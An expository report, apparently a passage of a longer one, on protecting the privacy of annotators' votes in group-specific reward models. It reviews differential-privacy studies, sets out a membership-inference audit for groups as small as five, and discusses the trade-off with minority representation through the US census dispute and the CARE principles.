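Developers often begin by training the chatbot to imitate the preferred answers, which uses the votes without any privacy protection. A company could easily miss this gap. PrivDPO avoids it by first training on both answers equally. The same caution applies to any early stage of a reward model's training that uses the group's votes.

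### Survey answers from whole regions

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, come closest to working with group preferences. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 120 societies about religion, politics and gender roles. For each question, they combined a region's answers into one, usually the median, and trained a language model to predict it. They do not report how many respondents each region had.

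Without protection, the model's average error was 0.092 of the answer scale. The best result with randomised response was 0.089, at ε = 16. At that setting, randomised response changes the answer to a four-option question about once in three million times. With only 1,500 training records, the model almost certainly trained on the original answers, so this result does not show that randomised response can protect privacy without reducing accuracy. DP-SGD did worse, with an error of 0.145 even at ε = 513.

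A second experiment, on survey answers from different countries, gives a more useful figure. With ε = 1, the model's answers had a similarity of 0.75 to people's real answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The untrained model scored 0.69, and the model trained without privacy protection scored 0.84. Protection at a meaningful privacy budget therefore removed more than half of the improvement from training.

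The stated budgets may also be too low. Qi and colleagues reworded each survey question 20 times, and they count each of the 1,500 training records as a separate chance for a flip. If their software randomised each rewording separately, it used the same regional answer 20 times with fresh noise, and simple addition gives a budget 20 times as large. They acknowledge that protecting a respondent would also mean adding up the budgets for every question that person answered.

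They also attacked an unprotected model and could often tell which region a set of answers came from. This is group inference, because the attack did not identify any individual respondent.

### Why a private model can still guess votes

A model trained with a small ε can still accurately predict the votes it was trained on. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show this in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* They trained models to recognise handwritten digits, treating the correct digit as the private label. One model with ε = 0.1 correctly identified 97.0% of new images, and an attacker who ran it on the training images recovered 96.2% of the private labels.

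The attacker did no better on the training images than on new ones, so the model had not memorised the labels. It had learned what digits look like. Wu and colleagues prove that no value of ε above zero can guarantee a limit on the accuracy of such guesses, because some labels are predictable from public information alone. What ε does limit is the attacker's advantage over the best guess that anyone could make without the training labels. The advantage is at most

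1 − 2/(1 + e^ε),

which is 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.05 for ε = 0.1. For a vote between two answers, the limit on how far the odds can move is stricter. An attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most 73% when ε = 1, a gain of 23 points.

In a test on advertising data, Wu and colleagues' attacker correctly guessed almost 97% of the private labels, which recorded whether someone had clicked on an advertisement. However, raw accuracy is a poor measure of leakage because clicks are rare, and an attacker who always guessed "no click" would have done about as well.

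A good guess about a member of the large group is usually group inference rather than a leak, but that is less reassuring in a group of five that tends to agree. Suppose an observer is sure that all five members vote alike but has no idea which answer they prefer. The company uses randomised response with ε = 1, and all five recorded votes are for A. Each record multiplies the odds that the group chose A by e, so the observer becomes 99.3% confident that any given member chose A. Without that member's record, the other four would still have made the observer 98.2% confident. The member's own vote added about one percentage point, so the differential privacy guarantee holds, but the observer can still infer all five votes with high confidence.

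## Testing a per-group reward model before release

A company can test how much a group's model reveals by attacking it before release. The test matters most when the company has trained without differential privacy, but it can also expose mistakes in differential privacy software. Nobody appears to have published an audit of a group-conditioned reward model, so the procedure below adapts audits of image classifiers, medical models, advertising data and synthetic text. The statistics are the hardest part to adapt, because a group of five gives an auditor only five people to test.

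### The audit in order

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the general method. The auditor trains a model many times, including a chosen record in some runs and leaving it out of others. An attacker guesses which runs included it, and the auditor converts the attacker's error rates into a lower bound on ε. For a reward model, the steps would be:

1. Decide what to protect, such as one vote or everything one person supplied, and what the attacker can see.
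2. Train comparison models with and without a chosen annotator, using the same settings as for the real model.
3. Score the pairs that this annotator judged in every comparison model, under each group label.
4. Set the attack's decision rule on some of the runs and measure its success on the others.
5. Subtract what an attacker could have guessed without the annotator's data, and calculate a confidence interval.
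6. Repeat this for every group, and report the worst result for any member as well as the average.

The person is usually the right unit to protect in a small group, because each member casts many votes. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) shows that training on a patient's past records shifted the model's predictions for that patient's later records, even when the patient's health had changed. A reward model might likewise pick up an annotator's habits and reveal their opinion on pairs outside the training data, which is another reason to protect the person. An auditor can check for this leakage by keeping a few of each member's pairs out of training and running the attack on those pairs too.

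The simulated attacker should know at least as much as the best-informed real one. For the small group, this attacker could be a colleague who can query the scores and has learned how the other four members voted. The auditor imitates this colleague by keeping the other four members' data the same in every comparison model, and imitates an outsider by varying their data as well.

Step 3 covers each label because comparing labels can isolate the influence of a few people. Suppose A leads by 1.39 under the label "Buddhist" and by 0.20 when the religion is left blank. The difference of 1.19 probably comes mostly from the Buddhist annotators.

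### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) tests whether a model's output looks more like that of models trained with a record or that of models trained without it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) notes that many researchers consider LiRA the best membership inference attack for someone who can train enough models for comparison. The paper assumes an attacker who trains 256 comparison models.

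For each comparison model, the auditor computes the score gap, which is the score of the answer the annotator chose minus the score of the rejected answer. With classifiers, LiRA uses log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, because these values roughly follow a bell curve. Under the Bradley-Terry model, applying the same formula to the predicted probability of the annotator's vote gives the score gap, so the auditor can use the gap directly.

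The auditor then fits one bell curve to the gaps from models trained with the annotator, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the gaps from models trained without them. If the real model's gap is s, the attack's score is

log [N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)],

where N is the height of each curve at s.

Suppose the gap averages 1.4 with the annotator and 0.6 without, and both standard deviations are 0.5. If the real model's gap is 1.5, the ratio of the two heights is about 5. An attacker who started with even odds would become 83% confident that the annotator took part. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, also give a formula for the attack's AUROC when both curves are bell-shaped:

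AUROC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In this example, the AUROC is 0.87.

To test whether a person's votes were in the training data, the auditor can average the gaps over all 40 votes in each comparison model and fit the curves to the averages. The spread of the averages already reflects any overlap between the votes. To test for label inference, the auditor would compare models trained on the true vote with models trained on the opposite vote.

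The comparison models must use the same training settings as the reward model being tested. Jebreel and Sánchez found that common measures against overfitting considerably weakened LiRA, a membership inference attack, without reducing accuracy. Auditing a copy trained without those measures would therefore overstate the risk.

### Restricting the attack to one group

Suleymanov and colleagues adapted LiRA to audit groups separately. Using only one group's records, they calculated the mean and variance of the scores with and without those records in the training data, then computed the likelihood ratio from these figures. Because such estimates can be unstable in small groups, they averaged 20 runs and checked the results against two attacks that don't assume the scores follow a bell curve. Their smallest real dataset had 1,000 records, so these precautions don't show that the method works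 for five people.

As Suleymanov and colleagues describe it, the adaptation fits one pair of curves to a whole group, which would blur the difference between a typical member and a lone dissenter. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that the attack is much stronger when its threshold is set separately for each record. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment in which the attack detected one record 99.9% of the time but the average record 4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for each record.

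Medical data show the same problem at the level of whole patients. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* reports attacks that were nearly always right about some patients even when their average success was close to chance. The researchers want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model (Technical University of Munich, 2026). For the small group, this would mean fitting separate curves for each of the five members and using the group's average only as a summary.

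### Correcting for what anyone could guess

A model that has learned a group's preferences can predict an annotator's votes without having memorised them, so the audit should measure only how much that annotator's own data improves the predictions.

Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, propose two measures of how much a release helps an attacker guess private labels. The additive measure is

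best success rate with the release − best success rate without it.

One of the releases they study is the share of positive labels in a small batch of records, which is very similar to a score gap that exactly fits a group's votes. If each person independently chooses A with probability p, and α is the share in the batch who do, the average gain is

min(p, 1 − p) − E[min(α, 1 − α)],

where E denotes the average over possible batches. For a group of five, this gives 19 percentage points when p = 0.5 but only 1.4 points when p = 0.8. The second figure looks harmless, but when p = 0.8, all five members agree on about a third of pairs, and the attacker then knows every vote for certain.

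The multiplicative measure shows this danger. It is the change in the attacker's log odds,

log(odds with the release) − log(odds without it).

Suppose an attacker is initially 80% sure that a member chose A. Learning that the group split 4 to 1 for A leaves the attacker's odds unchanged, while a 3 to 2 split for A changes the log odds by −0.98. If the vote for A was unanimous, the change is infinite. Differential privacy for labels keeps the change between −ε and ε.

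Busa-Fekete and colleagues found that randomised response gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy on the multiplicative measure, but on the additive measure it performed about as well as releasing plain shares. An auditor should therefore report both measures, and list the worst pairs as well as an average.

These formulas assume that the attacker already knows how the wider population votes. For a real group of five, it might be that nobody knows this, and some of the apparent gain would then come from group inference. Given the definition of individual disclosure, a better baseline is the success rate of the same attack on models trained without the person's votes.

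### Telling real votes from invented ones

In *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of unequal baselines by generating alternative labels. For each training record, a coin toss decides whether the attacker sees the true label or one drawn at random from a reference model's predictions. The attacker must then guess which of the two it is. If the reference model is good enough, an attacker without access to the trained model will be right 50% of the time on every record, however predictable the true label is.

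Applied to votes, the attack's score for the vote v shown to the attacker would be

[M(v) − M′(v)] · [1 − M′(v)]²,

where M(v) is the probability that the audited model gives to the vote and M′(v) is the probability under the reference model. If the group's model gives a vote for B 60% and the reference model gives it 20%, the score is 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.26. For a vote for A, with probabilities of 90% and 80%, it is only 0.004. The attacker can decline to guess when the score is close to zero, so the test concentrates on unexpected votes, such as those of a dissenter.

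Kalemaj and colleagues audited image labels and records of whether people clicked on ads. The table shows the range of lower bounds on ε across several training methods.

| Privacy budget used in training | Image labels | Advertising clicks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2.13 to 2.53 | 1.31 to 1.60 |
| ε = 10 (images) or 8 (clicks) | 1.86 to 2.22 | 1.26 to 1.48 |
| ε = 1 | 0.43 to 0.90 | 0.34 to 0.61 |
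| ε = 0.1 | Not tested | 0.06 |

The bounds were similar to those from a membership inference attack on the same models. The method also needs no changes to the training data, which would suit a company that can't afford repeated retraining.

The audit is less reliable for small groups because it uses a reference model to invent votes. If that model is poor, the invented votes are easy to recognise and the audit overstates the leak. A reference model trained on everyone outside the small group wouldn't reflect the group's tastes, and one trained on the group's other four members would estimate them badly. A company could check for this by running the same attack on a group model trained without the person in question. Any success there would come from the reference model, not from that person's data.

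### Why five people are too few

If an attack identifies none of the group's five members, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 0% to 52%. An attack with success rate p would miss all five members with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is 2.5% when p = 52%. This method of calculating the range is called the Clopper-Pearson interval, and *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) uses it to set limits on an attack's error rates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) lists it as a popular choice, but also finds several audits that report no interval.

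Five trials can't prove a leak either. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) gives a lower bound on ε that amounts to

log[(TPR_low − δ) / FPR_high],

where TPR_low is the lowest plausible rate of correct detections and FPR_high is the highest plausible rate of false alarms. A negative result counts as zero. With five runs that include the annotator and five that don't, even an attack that makes no mistakes gives 48% for the first and 52% for the second, so the bound is zero. The table shows how both problems shrink with more runs, taking δ as zero.

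| Runs with and without the annotator | Highest plausible success rate after no successes | Highest ε that a perfect attack could prove |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of each | 52% | 0 |
| 20 of each | 17% | 1.6 |
| 100 of each | 4% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 of each | 0.4% | 5.6 |

These limits hold only if the auditor chooses the attack's threshold before seeing the final results. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that a threshold fixed in advance keeps the interval valid but may make the attack weaker than necessary. Setting the threshold on separate runs, as in step 4, reduces that loss of strength.

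### Retraining many times

The most direct remedy is to repeat the experiment on the same people. The company could train 100 models on all five members' votes and 100 more for each member, leaving out that member's votes, for a total of 600. This is practical when the group has its own model, because each run trains on only 200 votes, rather than the 40,000 needed when all the groups share a model.

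Auditors often save effort by leaving out a random half of the people in each run, so that they can use every model to test everyone. In the small group, this would leave two or three members on average and roughly double each one's influence. Leaving out one member at a time avoids exaggerating that influence.

Repeated runs measure the risk from an attacker who knows the other four members' data. If training involves little randomness, the results from models trained with and without a member's data will hardly overlap, and the attack will almost always succeed. That would be a real weakness against a well-informed insider, but only weak evidence about the risk from a stranger. The result also applies only to these five people, not to anyone who joins later.

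### Building artificial groups of five

A company can also divide the 500 members of the large group into 100 artificial groups of five, train a model for each group and attack every model. Varying the groupings also simulates an attack by an outsider who doesn't know the other members' votes.

Random groups drawn from 500 people largely avoid a bias that Jälkö and colleagues found in common audits. When each comparison model uses half of a fixed pool of records, the models are too similar, and their scores vary about half as much as they should. An attack with a true AUROC of 0.70 would then appear to have one of 0.77. A group of five uses only 1% of the pool, so the error is negligible.

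The artificial groups must have five members each, because attacking a model trained on the whole large group would miss the effect of group size. That effect can be large. For one of the image classifiers tested in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024), at a false-alarm rate of 10%, LiRA detected 27% of training images when there were 256 per class. With 32,768 per class, it detected 11%, barely above the 10% expected by chance.

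This remedy assumes that people in the large group are as easy to expose as those in the small one. A minority with unusual tastes may be easier to expose, because a model has more to memorise when it can't predict someone's votes from what it has already learned. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* found that attacks were disproportionately successful against underrepresented patients. The company could choose artificial groups whose members agree with each other about as often as the small group's do, but it can't match the small group in every respect.

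The five members of an artificial group also affect one another's results. An auditor who finds no successes among 500 people should therefore calculate the confidence interval from 100 groups, which gives an upper limit of 4%, rather than from 500 people, which gives 0.7%.

### Planting test annotators

The auditor can instead train test copies of the model with invented annotators added and check whether the attack detects them. If their votes are coin tosses, nobody can predict them from the group's tastes, so the baseline is exactly 50%. The released model should be trained without them, because one invented annotator would supply a sixth of the enlarged group's votes.

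The result depends heavily on how unusual the test users are. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) found this in *Canaries in the Bank*, an audit of Private Evolution, which is a method for making synthetic text. In this method, people's devices vote for the candidate texts closest to their own data, and a server receives only noisy totals. The researchers added test users and replaced about 1% of the candidates with texts designed to reveal them. The theoretical ε was 1.695.

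| Type of test user | Highest lower bound on ε, Yelp reviews | Highest lower bound on ε, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| A real person's records | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Random strings of characters | 1.11 | 1.09 |

Test annotators who vote like everyone else could make a reward model look safer than it is for an unusual group member, while those who vote at random could make it look riskier than it is for any real person. Using both kinds would give the company a range of risk estimates.

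Aketi and colleagues reported the worst result among five test users for each attack. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% overall, they allowed 1% for each user. The same correction should apply to the small group's five members. The researchers also ran a million trials of each kind, which is feasible for adding up noisy votes but not for retraining a language model.

Adding several test annotators to one small group is a poor way to save effort, because each would affect the others' results. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a toolkit for these audits, warns that one of the toolkit's methods for calculating confidence intervals assumes independent results.

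### Results that should block a release

The company should set its limits before the audit starts. A lower bound on ε above the promised privacy budget should always block release, because it points to an error in the software or the accounting. A gain above the company's limit for any one member should always block release too, even if the group's average is low.

The auditor can find some failures without retraining the model, by listing the pairs on which all five members agreed and checking whether the model's scores make that agreement obvious. If they do for a pair that concerns religion or another sensitive subject, the company should withhold the group's scores or change how it trains the model.

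An inconclusive result should also block release if the company must show that the risk is insignificant for every member. Suppose the company's limit is a 10-point gain for an attacker over a 50% baseline. With 100 runs that include a member and 100 that don't, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the audit can confirm that a leak-free model meets the limit. Confirming a 1-point limit would take about 9,600 runs per member.

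The auditor should also consider how many candidates an attacker has in mind, because the same attack is much more dangerous in a small community. Suppose an attack detects half of all members and wrongly flags 10% of other people. If one candidate in ten took part, only 36% of those flagged are members. Jebreel and Sánchez recommend assuming a low proportion of members like this because training data usually cover a small part of the population. But if a colleague has narrowed the list to ten people, five of whom took part, 83% of those flagged would be members.

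### What a passed audit can miss

*Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* treats a successful attack as evidence that a privacy guarantee has failed, but never treats an unsuccessful one as proof of privacy. Someone else may have a better attack. Correctly implemented differential privacy also limits attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Even repeated runs of the same attack can expose different people. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested seven attacks on classifiers, six of which involved randomness. When they repeated one of those six with a different random seed, on average fewer than 40% of the training records detected in either run were detected in both. Combining several runs of the strongest attacks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, found about five times as many training records as one run,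 but also raised more false alarms. Wang and colleagues used six runs of each attack because the results had usually begun to settle by then. Jebreel and Sánchez found that rankings of the most exposed records were more stable than lists of all records above a threshold, so an auditor could rank the five members in each run and look for anyone who is repeatedly near the top.

A low lower bound on ε is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. The advertising models that Kalemaj and colleagues trained without privacy protection had no guaranteed upper limit on ε, yet the audit produced lower bounds of only 1.31 to 1.60. A company with a similar result for its own unprotected model could not conclude that the true ε was close to it.

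An audit also covers only the model version the company tested. If a member withdraws and the company retrains the model, it has to test the old and new versions together before releasing the new one, because separate tests would miss what someone could learn about that member by comparing the two (differencing).

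## Weighing a minority's representation against its members' privacy

If a small group's model fails its privacy audit, the company can protect the members by withholding the model. The group then has to rely on a general model, whose scores mostly reflect other people's preferences. In the invented example, four of the five members chose A on one pair, compared with 40% of all 1,000 annotators. A general model would score B higher on that pair, matching only one member's choice, whereas the group's own model would match four.

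The two harms tend to arise on the same pairs, those where the group votes differently from everyone else. On these pairs, the group's own model corrects the general scores, but it also gives an outsider new information about five people. Where the group votes like everyone else, its model adds little to either its representation or what an attacker could already guess. The company therefore can't easily remove the revealing part of the model without losing the useful part.

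### Whose opinions reward models already favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from US opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to one. Elle then compared these with the share of each group that chose each answer, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

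The models differed widely in how well they matched people overall. In a similar test on PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly by how well they matched them. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and did worse for some religious groups and for people with more extreme political views. The order was most consistent across income bands (0.91) and much less so across ethnic groups (0.30).

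This is direct evidence that ordinary reward models represent some groups better than others. It is weaker evidence about the size of the problem, because a survey answer such as "a great deal" is very different from a chatbot's reply. Three of the seven models also came from the same developer, OpenAssistant, so some of the agreement between models may reflect shared training data.

Elle also tried to steer the models towards a group's views through the prompt, and found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases. So a company probably can't get good scores for the small group by naming it in a general model's prompt. It needs votes from the group's members, and collecting those votes creates the privacy risk.

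The choice of annotators also affects the finished chatbot. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot replies on gender-related subjects. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

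The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher in models trained on white participants' ratings than in those trained on Black participants'.

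Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the results. Black users may have a different idea of emotional awareness than GPT-4o-mini does, so the last figure doesn't show that they would find a chatbot trained on Black participants' ratings less emotionally aware. The experiment does show that swapping one group's feedback for another's measurably changes a chatbot. It didn't use a separate reward model, so applying this finding to group-conditioned reward models requires an inference, though a small one.

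Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's answer and 0.039 for training only on replies on which all raters agreed.

For a small group, training on the majority's choice alone would protect privacy better, because splits of 5 to 0, 4 to 1 and 3 to 2 would all look the same. The lone dissenter in a 4 to 1 split would know only that at least three of the other four chose the opposite answer. But the company would discard the minority votes, which made the chatbot better in this experiment.

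### Small groups are easier to expose

Suleymanov and colleagues measured privacy and accuracy separately for each group, so their experiments come closest to testing both harms together. Their models predicted yes-or-no outcomes from tabular data about people such as bank customers and criminal defendants, and none was a reward model.

The researchers used six real datasets, of 1,000 to 30,448 records each, and one synthetic dataset. They divided each dataset into four subgroups by whether people belonged to the privileged group (white people, for example) and whether their recorded outcome was favourable. They trained decision trees, random forests and neural networks, and ran three membership inference attacks on every subgroup.

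Every attack the researchers used consistently worked best on the smallest subgroups. *Privacy for All* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) had already found that such attacks expose some race and gender groups more than others. In its tests, differential privacy changed the differences between groups but did not remove them.

Suleymanov and colleagues also tested five methods for making a model's predictions fairer. The methods had mixed effects on privacy:

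- Reweighing, which counts underrepresented records more heavily during training, reduced the risk slightly.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction, which imposes a fairness rule during training, reduced the risk most for random forests but did poorly with the simpler models.
- Calibrated equalised odds, which adjusts predictions after training, brought attacks close to guessing. It also moved errors between groups unpredictably.
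- The other two methods, which alter the training data, helped on some datasets and not on others.

So predictions can be made fairer without increasing leakage. But none of the methods removed the link between a group's size and its privacy risk. They also changed some subgroups' accuracy by as much as 33%, even though overall accuracy stayed within about 3% of its original level.

The result for reweighing may not carry over to a group of five annotators. To give the small group as much influence as the large one in a shared model, the company would have to count each of the small group's 200 votes 100 times. Each member would then have as much influence as 100 members of the large group, and the small group would lose most of the privacy protection it got from sharing a model.

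### When protection costs a group its accuracy

Differential privacy reduced the success rate of most attacks in these experiments to roughly that of guessing, but the loss of accuracy was very uneven. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Suleymanov and colleagues trained random forests with differential privacy and no fairness method.

| Data | Unprivileged, unfavourable outcome | Privileged, unfavourable outcome | Unprivileged, favourable outcome | Privileged, favourable outcome |
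|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers, by age | +4 | +2 | −40 | −35 |
| Defendants, by race | +13 | +14 | −30 | −37 |
| Health survey, by race | +2 | +5 | −25 | −33 |
| Synthetic | −25 | −1 | +2 | +2 |

In the three real datasets, accuracy fell sharply for people with favourable outcomes, including those in the privileged group, and was below 5% in some tests. A noisy model that predicts the unfavourable outcome for almost everyone would produce this pattern, so these results do not show that differential privacy mainly hurts minorities.

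The synthetic data are more informative about size. By design, the unprivileged group makes up 20% of the 2,500 records, and only a tenth of that group, about 50 records, has the unfavourable outcome. Of the four subgroups, this was the only one to lose much accuracy and the only one for which the attack remained more than two points away from guessing.

A small group can therefore lose accuracy to a privacy measure that doesn't protect it. This also happened to white defendants with a favourable outcome, an underrepresented subgroup in the data on race. With ε = 3, attacks on them performed close to random guessing under only one of five fairness settings. With ε = 5, none of the five settings brought attacks close to guessing, and model accuracy fell by up to 49%. The other subgroups stayed protected.

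Suleymanov and colleagues warn that differential privacy can also make a model look fairer by lowering accuracy until the gaps between groups narrow. A company should therefore check how well the small group's model predicts that group's votes, not only how it compares with the large group's model. The small group has five annotators, a tenth of the number of people represented by the 50 synthetic records, so it would probably fare worse.

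### The dispute over noise in the US census

The US Census Bureau has had to make this choice for real communities. Federal law forbids it to publish information that identifies a person, and it used differential privacy to add random noise to its 2020 census figures. *Big news on disclosure avoidance* (2026), a post on a forum for users of federal data, says that according to the bureau's research, older methods such as swapping records between places were not designed to withstand modern attempts to reconstruct the data.

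Tribal organisations objected that the noise could make their communities' figures unusable. The National Congress of American Indians' *2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System* (2021) examined two trial runs in which the bureau applied the new method to 2010 data. Of the 617 tribal areas it covered, 353 had fewer than 500 residents, too few for the bureau's accuracy target to apply.

| Effect on total population | Privacy budget of 4.5 | Privacy budget of 12.2 |
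|---|---|---|
| Areas that lost more than 10% of their residents | 41 | 18 |
| Areas that lost all their residents | 3 | 2 |
| Largest loss in one area | 1,107 people | 242 people |
| Net change across all areas | −2,444 people | −1,095 people |

The areas whose counts fell to zero had fewer than 15 residents. With the larger budget, counts fell in 265 areas and rose in 280, so an average over all areas would show a much smaller change than the result for any one tribe. These are trial results, not the published 2020 counts, though the bureau had indicated that the larger budget was close to the one it would use.

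Tribal leaders asked the bureau to publish an exact total for every tribal area, as it did for every state, but the bureau did not adopt the proposal. The National Congress of American Indians argued that errors of this size matter because governments use the counts for funding, redistricting and local planning.

Five years later, the federal government banned the noise. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, requires the bureau to protect people mainly by coarsening figures (rounding or grouping them) and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The order also bans synthetic data and record swapping, which the bureau had used before.

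The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) justifies the policy by citing concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Officials have also said that people lose trust in figures when the methods behind them are hard to explain, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026). The bureau accepts that its remaining methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups, and says it is looking for ways to meet their needs.

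Many data users expect small communities to lose more under the ban than they did under the noise. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users argues that rounding can be less accurate than modern methods, and that the bureau may have to suppress tribal and rural figures or merge them into categories too broad to be useful. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically".

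The argument has since spread from how the bureau publishes data to what it collects. Sobotta (2026) reports in *Tribal Leaders Push Back on Proposed Census Changes* that more than 500 tribal leaders attended an October 2026 consultation on proposals to remove questions about tribal identity from the 2030 census. APDU says the ban on noise is being used to justify dropping some demographic information. Fosha (2026) warns in *What Proposed 2030 Census Changes Could Mean for Native Communities* that the changes could make it harder to protect Native voting rights and direct resources to Native communities.

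The census shows how each kind of protection would affect a very small group in a reward model. Adding noise leaves the group with its own figure, which may be badly wrong. Coarsening avoids random errors, but the group may no longer have its own figure. Unlike the bureau, which cannot add residents to a village of 15, the company can recruit more annotators.

### Disclosing who is behind the scores

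Some researchers want developers to publish more about the groups behind their reward models. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that pooled votes can't reveal what subgroups want, however many votes there are. If votes between two options split evenly, people may be divided into two firm camps of equal size, or everyone may be undecided. Without information about who cast them, the votes fit both explanations equally well.

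The paper supports this with a simulation of two subgroups that hold opposite preferences about five features of an answer. A single reward model fitted to the pooled votes gave every feature a weight close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled preferences, a typical error of about 9 percentage points, and 0.06 to 0.07 within each subgroup, a typical error of about 25 points. A developer who checked only the pooled error would think the model worked.

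The paper proposes that authors disclose four things:

1. which subgroups the data contain, and in what proportions
2. the estimated preferences within each subgroup, with their uncertainty
3. how much the pooled result hides
4. how far the results depend on the assumed mix of subgroups.

For large groups, this would let outsiders check whether a model represents the people it is meant to represent. But for a group of five, the first two items could give an attacker most of what they need, because those items reveal the group's size and help a colleague work out who is in it.

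Leaving out the size may not help if the company reports uncertainty. A standard way to estimate a share is to treat every value as equally likely at first and then update on the votes. If four of five members chose A, the estimate is 71%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Anyone can work backwards from an estimate m and a standard deviation s, because the number of votes is

m(1 − m)/s² − 3.

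With m = 0.71 and s = 0.16, this gives five votes in total. The number of votes for A is m × (5 + 2) − 1, which rounds to four, so the company would have unintentionally published the exact four-to-one split.

Reporting a group's size as a range can still reveal the exact number. If the company states only that the group has between five and nine members, and the scores closely fit a share of 80%, the group must have five, because no other size in that range can produce exactly 80%.

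The company can still meet most of the paper's aims by publishing all four items for groups above its minimum size and combining smaller groups into one entry giving their total membership and average error. That entry would have to cover several groups, since an entry for only one would reveal that group's size and error. An independent auditor could check the details in confidence. The public would learn that small groups exist and how badly the model serves them on average, but a particular community couldn't look up its own result.

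*Position: Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for learning each individual's preferences, because pooling them serves an average user who may not exist. A model of one person reveals the most about that person if others can query it. Restricting access to that person removes much of the privacy risk, but the model then can't represent a community to others.

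### Who should decide

The simplest arrangement is to let the developer decide. The developer has the audit results and can weigh them against the benefit to the group's users. But the developer also gains from a release, while the five members bear the risk. Federal officials made a similar choice on behalf of the people affected when they added noise to the 2020 census and then banned it in 2026, and small communities had reason to object both times. Under this arrangement, the developer doesn't have to listen if one of the five annotators objects.

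A second position is that each annotator should decide by giving or refusing consent. The request would have to describe the specific risk, such as "a colleague who knows your name could probably work out how you voted on 13 of the 40 questions", rather than say "we may share aggregated preferences". The company can't give such a figure until it has trained and audited the model, so it needs to ask once before training and again before release.

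Requiring everyone's consent is realistic only for small groups. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that everyone agrees is 59% in a group of five, 12% in a group of 20, and practically zero in a group of 500. In the large group, the company can leave out the people who refuse, because each one hardly affects the scores.

Suppose a group has five members, the minimum group size is five, and one member objects. Leaving out that person's votes takes the group below the minimum, so the other four lose their model too. If the company lowers the minimum to four, it can train the model without the objector's votes. But refusing consent can't prevent group inference, because people may still guess the objector's opinions from the scores of four like-minded colleagues.

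The refusal can also become known. If the company announces a group of five and then releases scores for four, colleagues will wonder who dropped out, and members who want the model may pressure whoever they suspect. The company should ask each member privately and announce a group's size only after everyone has answered. If it decides against a release, it should not say whether the reason was an objection or a failed audit.

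A third position gives the decision to the group as a whole. Its best-known statement is the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the principle of authority to control, Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their communities, including data that identify no individual.

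This position covers a harm that individual consent leaves out. A model labelled with a tribe's name affects how chatbots treat everyone in the tribe, and lets outsiders draw conclusions about members who never voted. Five annotators can't agree to that on behalf of thousands, and they may not be typical of the tribe. Ali and colleagues found limited agreement between raters of the same gender, race or political leaning, even in much larger groups.

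Finding someone who can speak for the group is difficult. A tribal nation has a government, but five Buddhists who signed up separately on a recruitment website have no common representative, and the CARE principles apply to them only by analogy. Community leaders may also know the annotators personally, which would make them some of the best-informed potential attackers. Leaders could still review a summary of the audit and examples of the chatbot's behaviour without seeing the group's scores.

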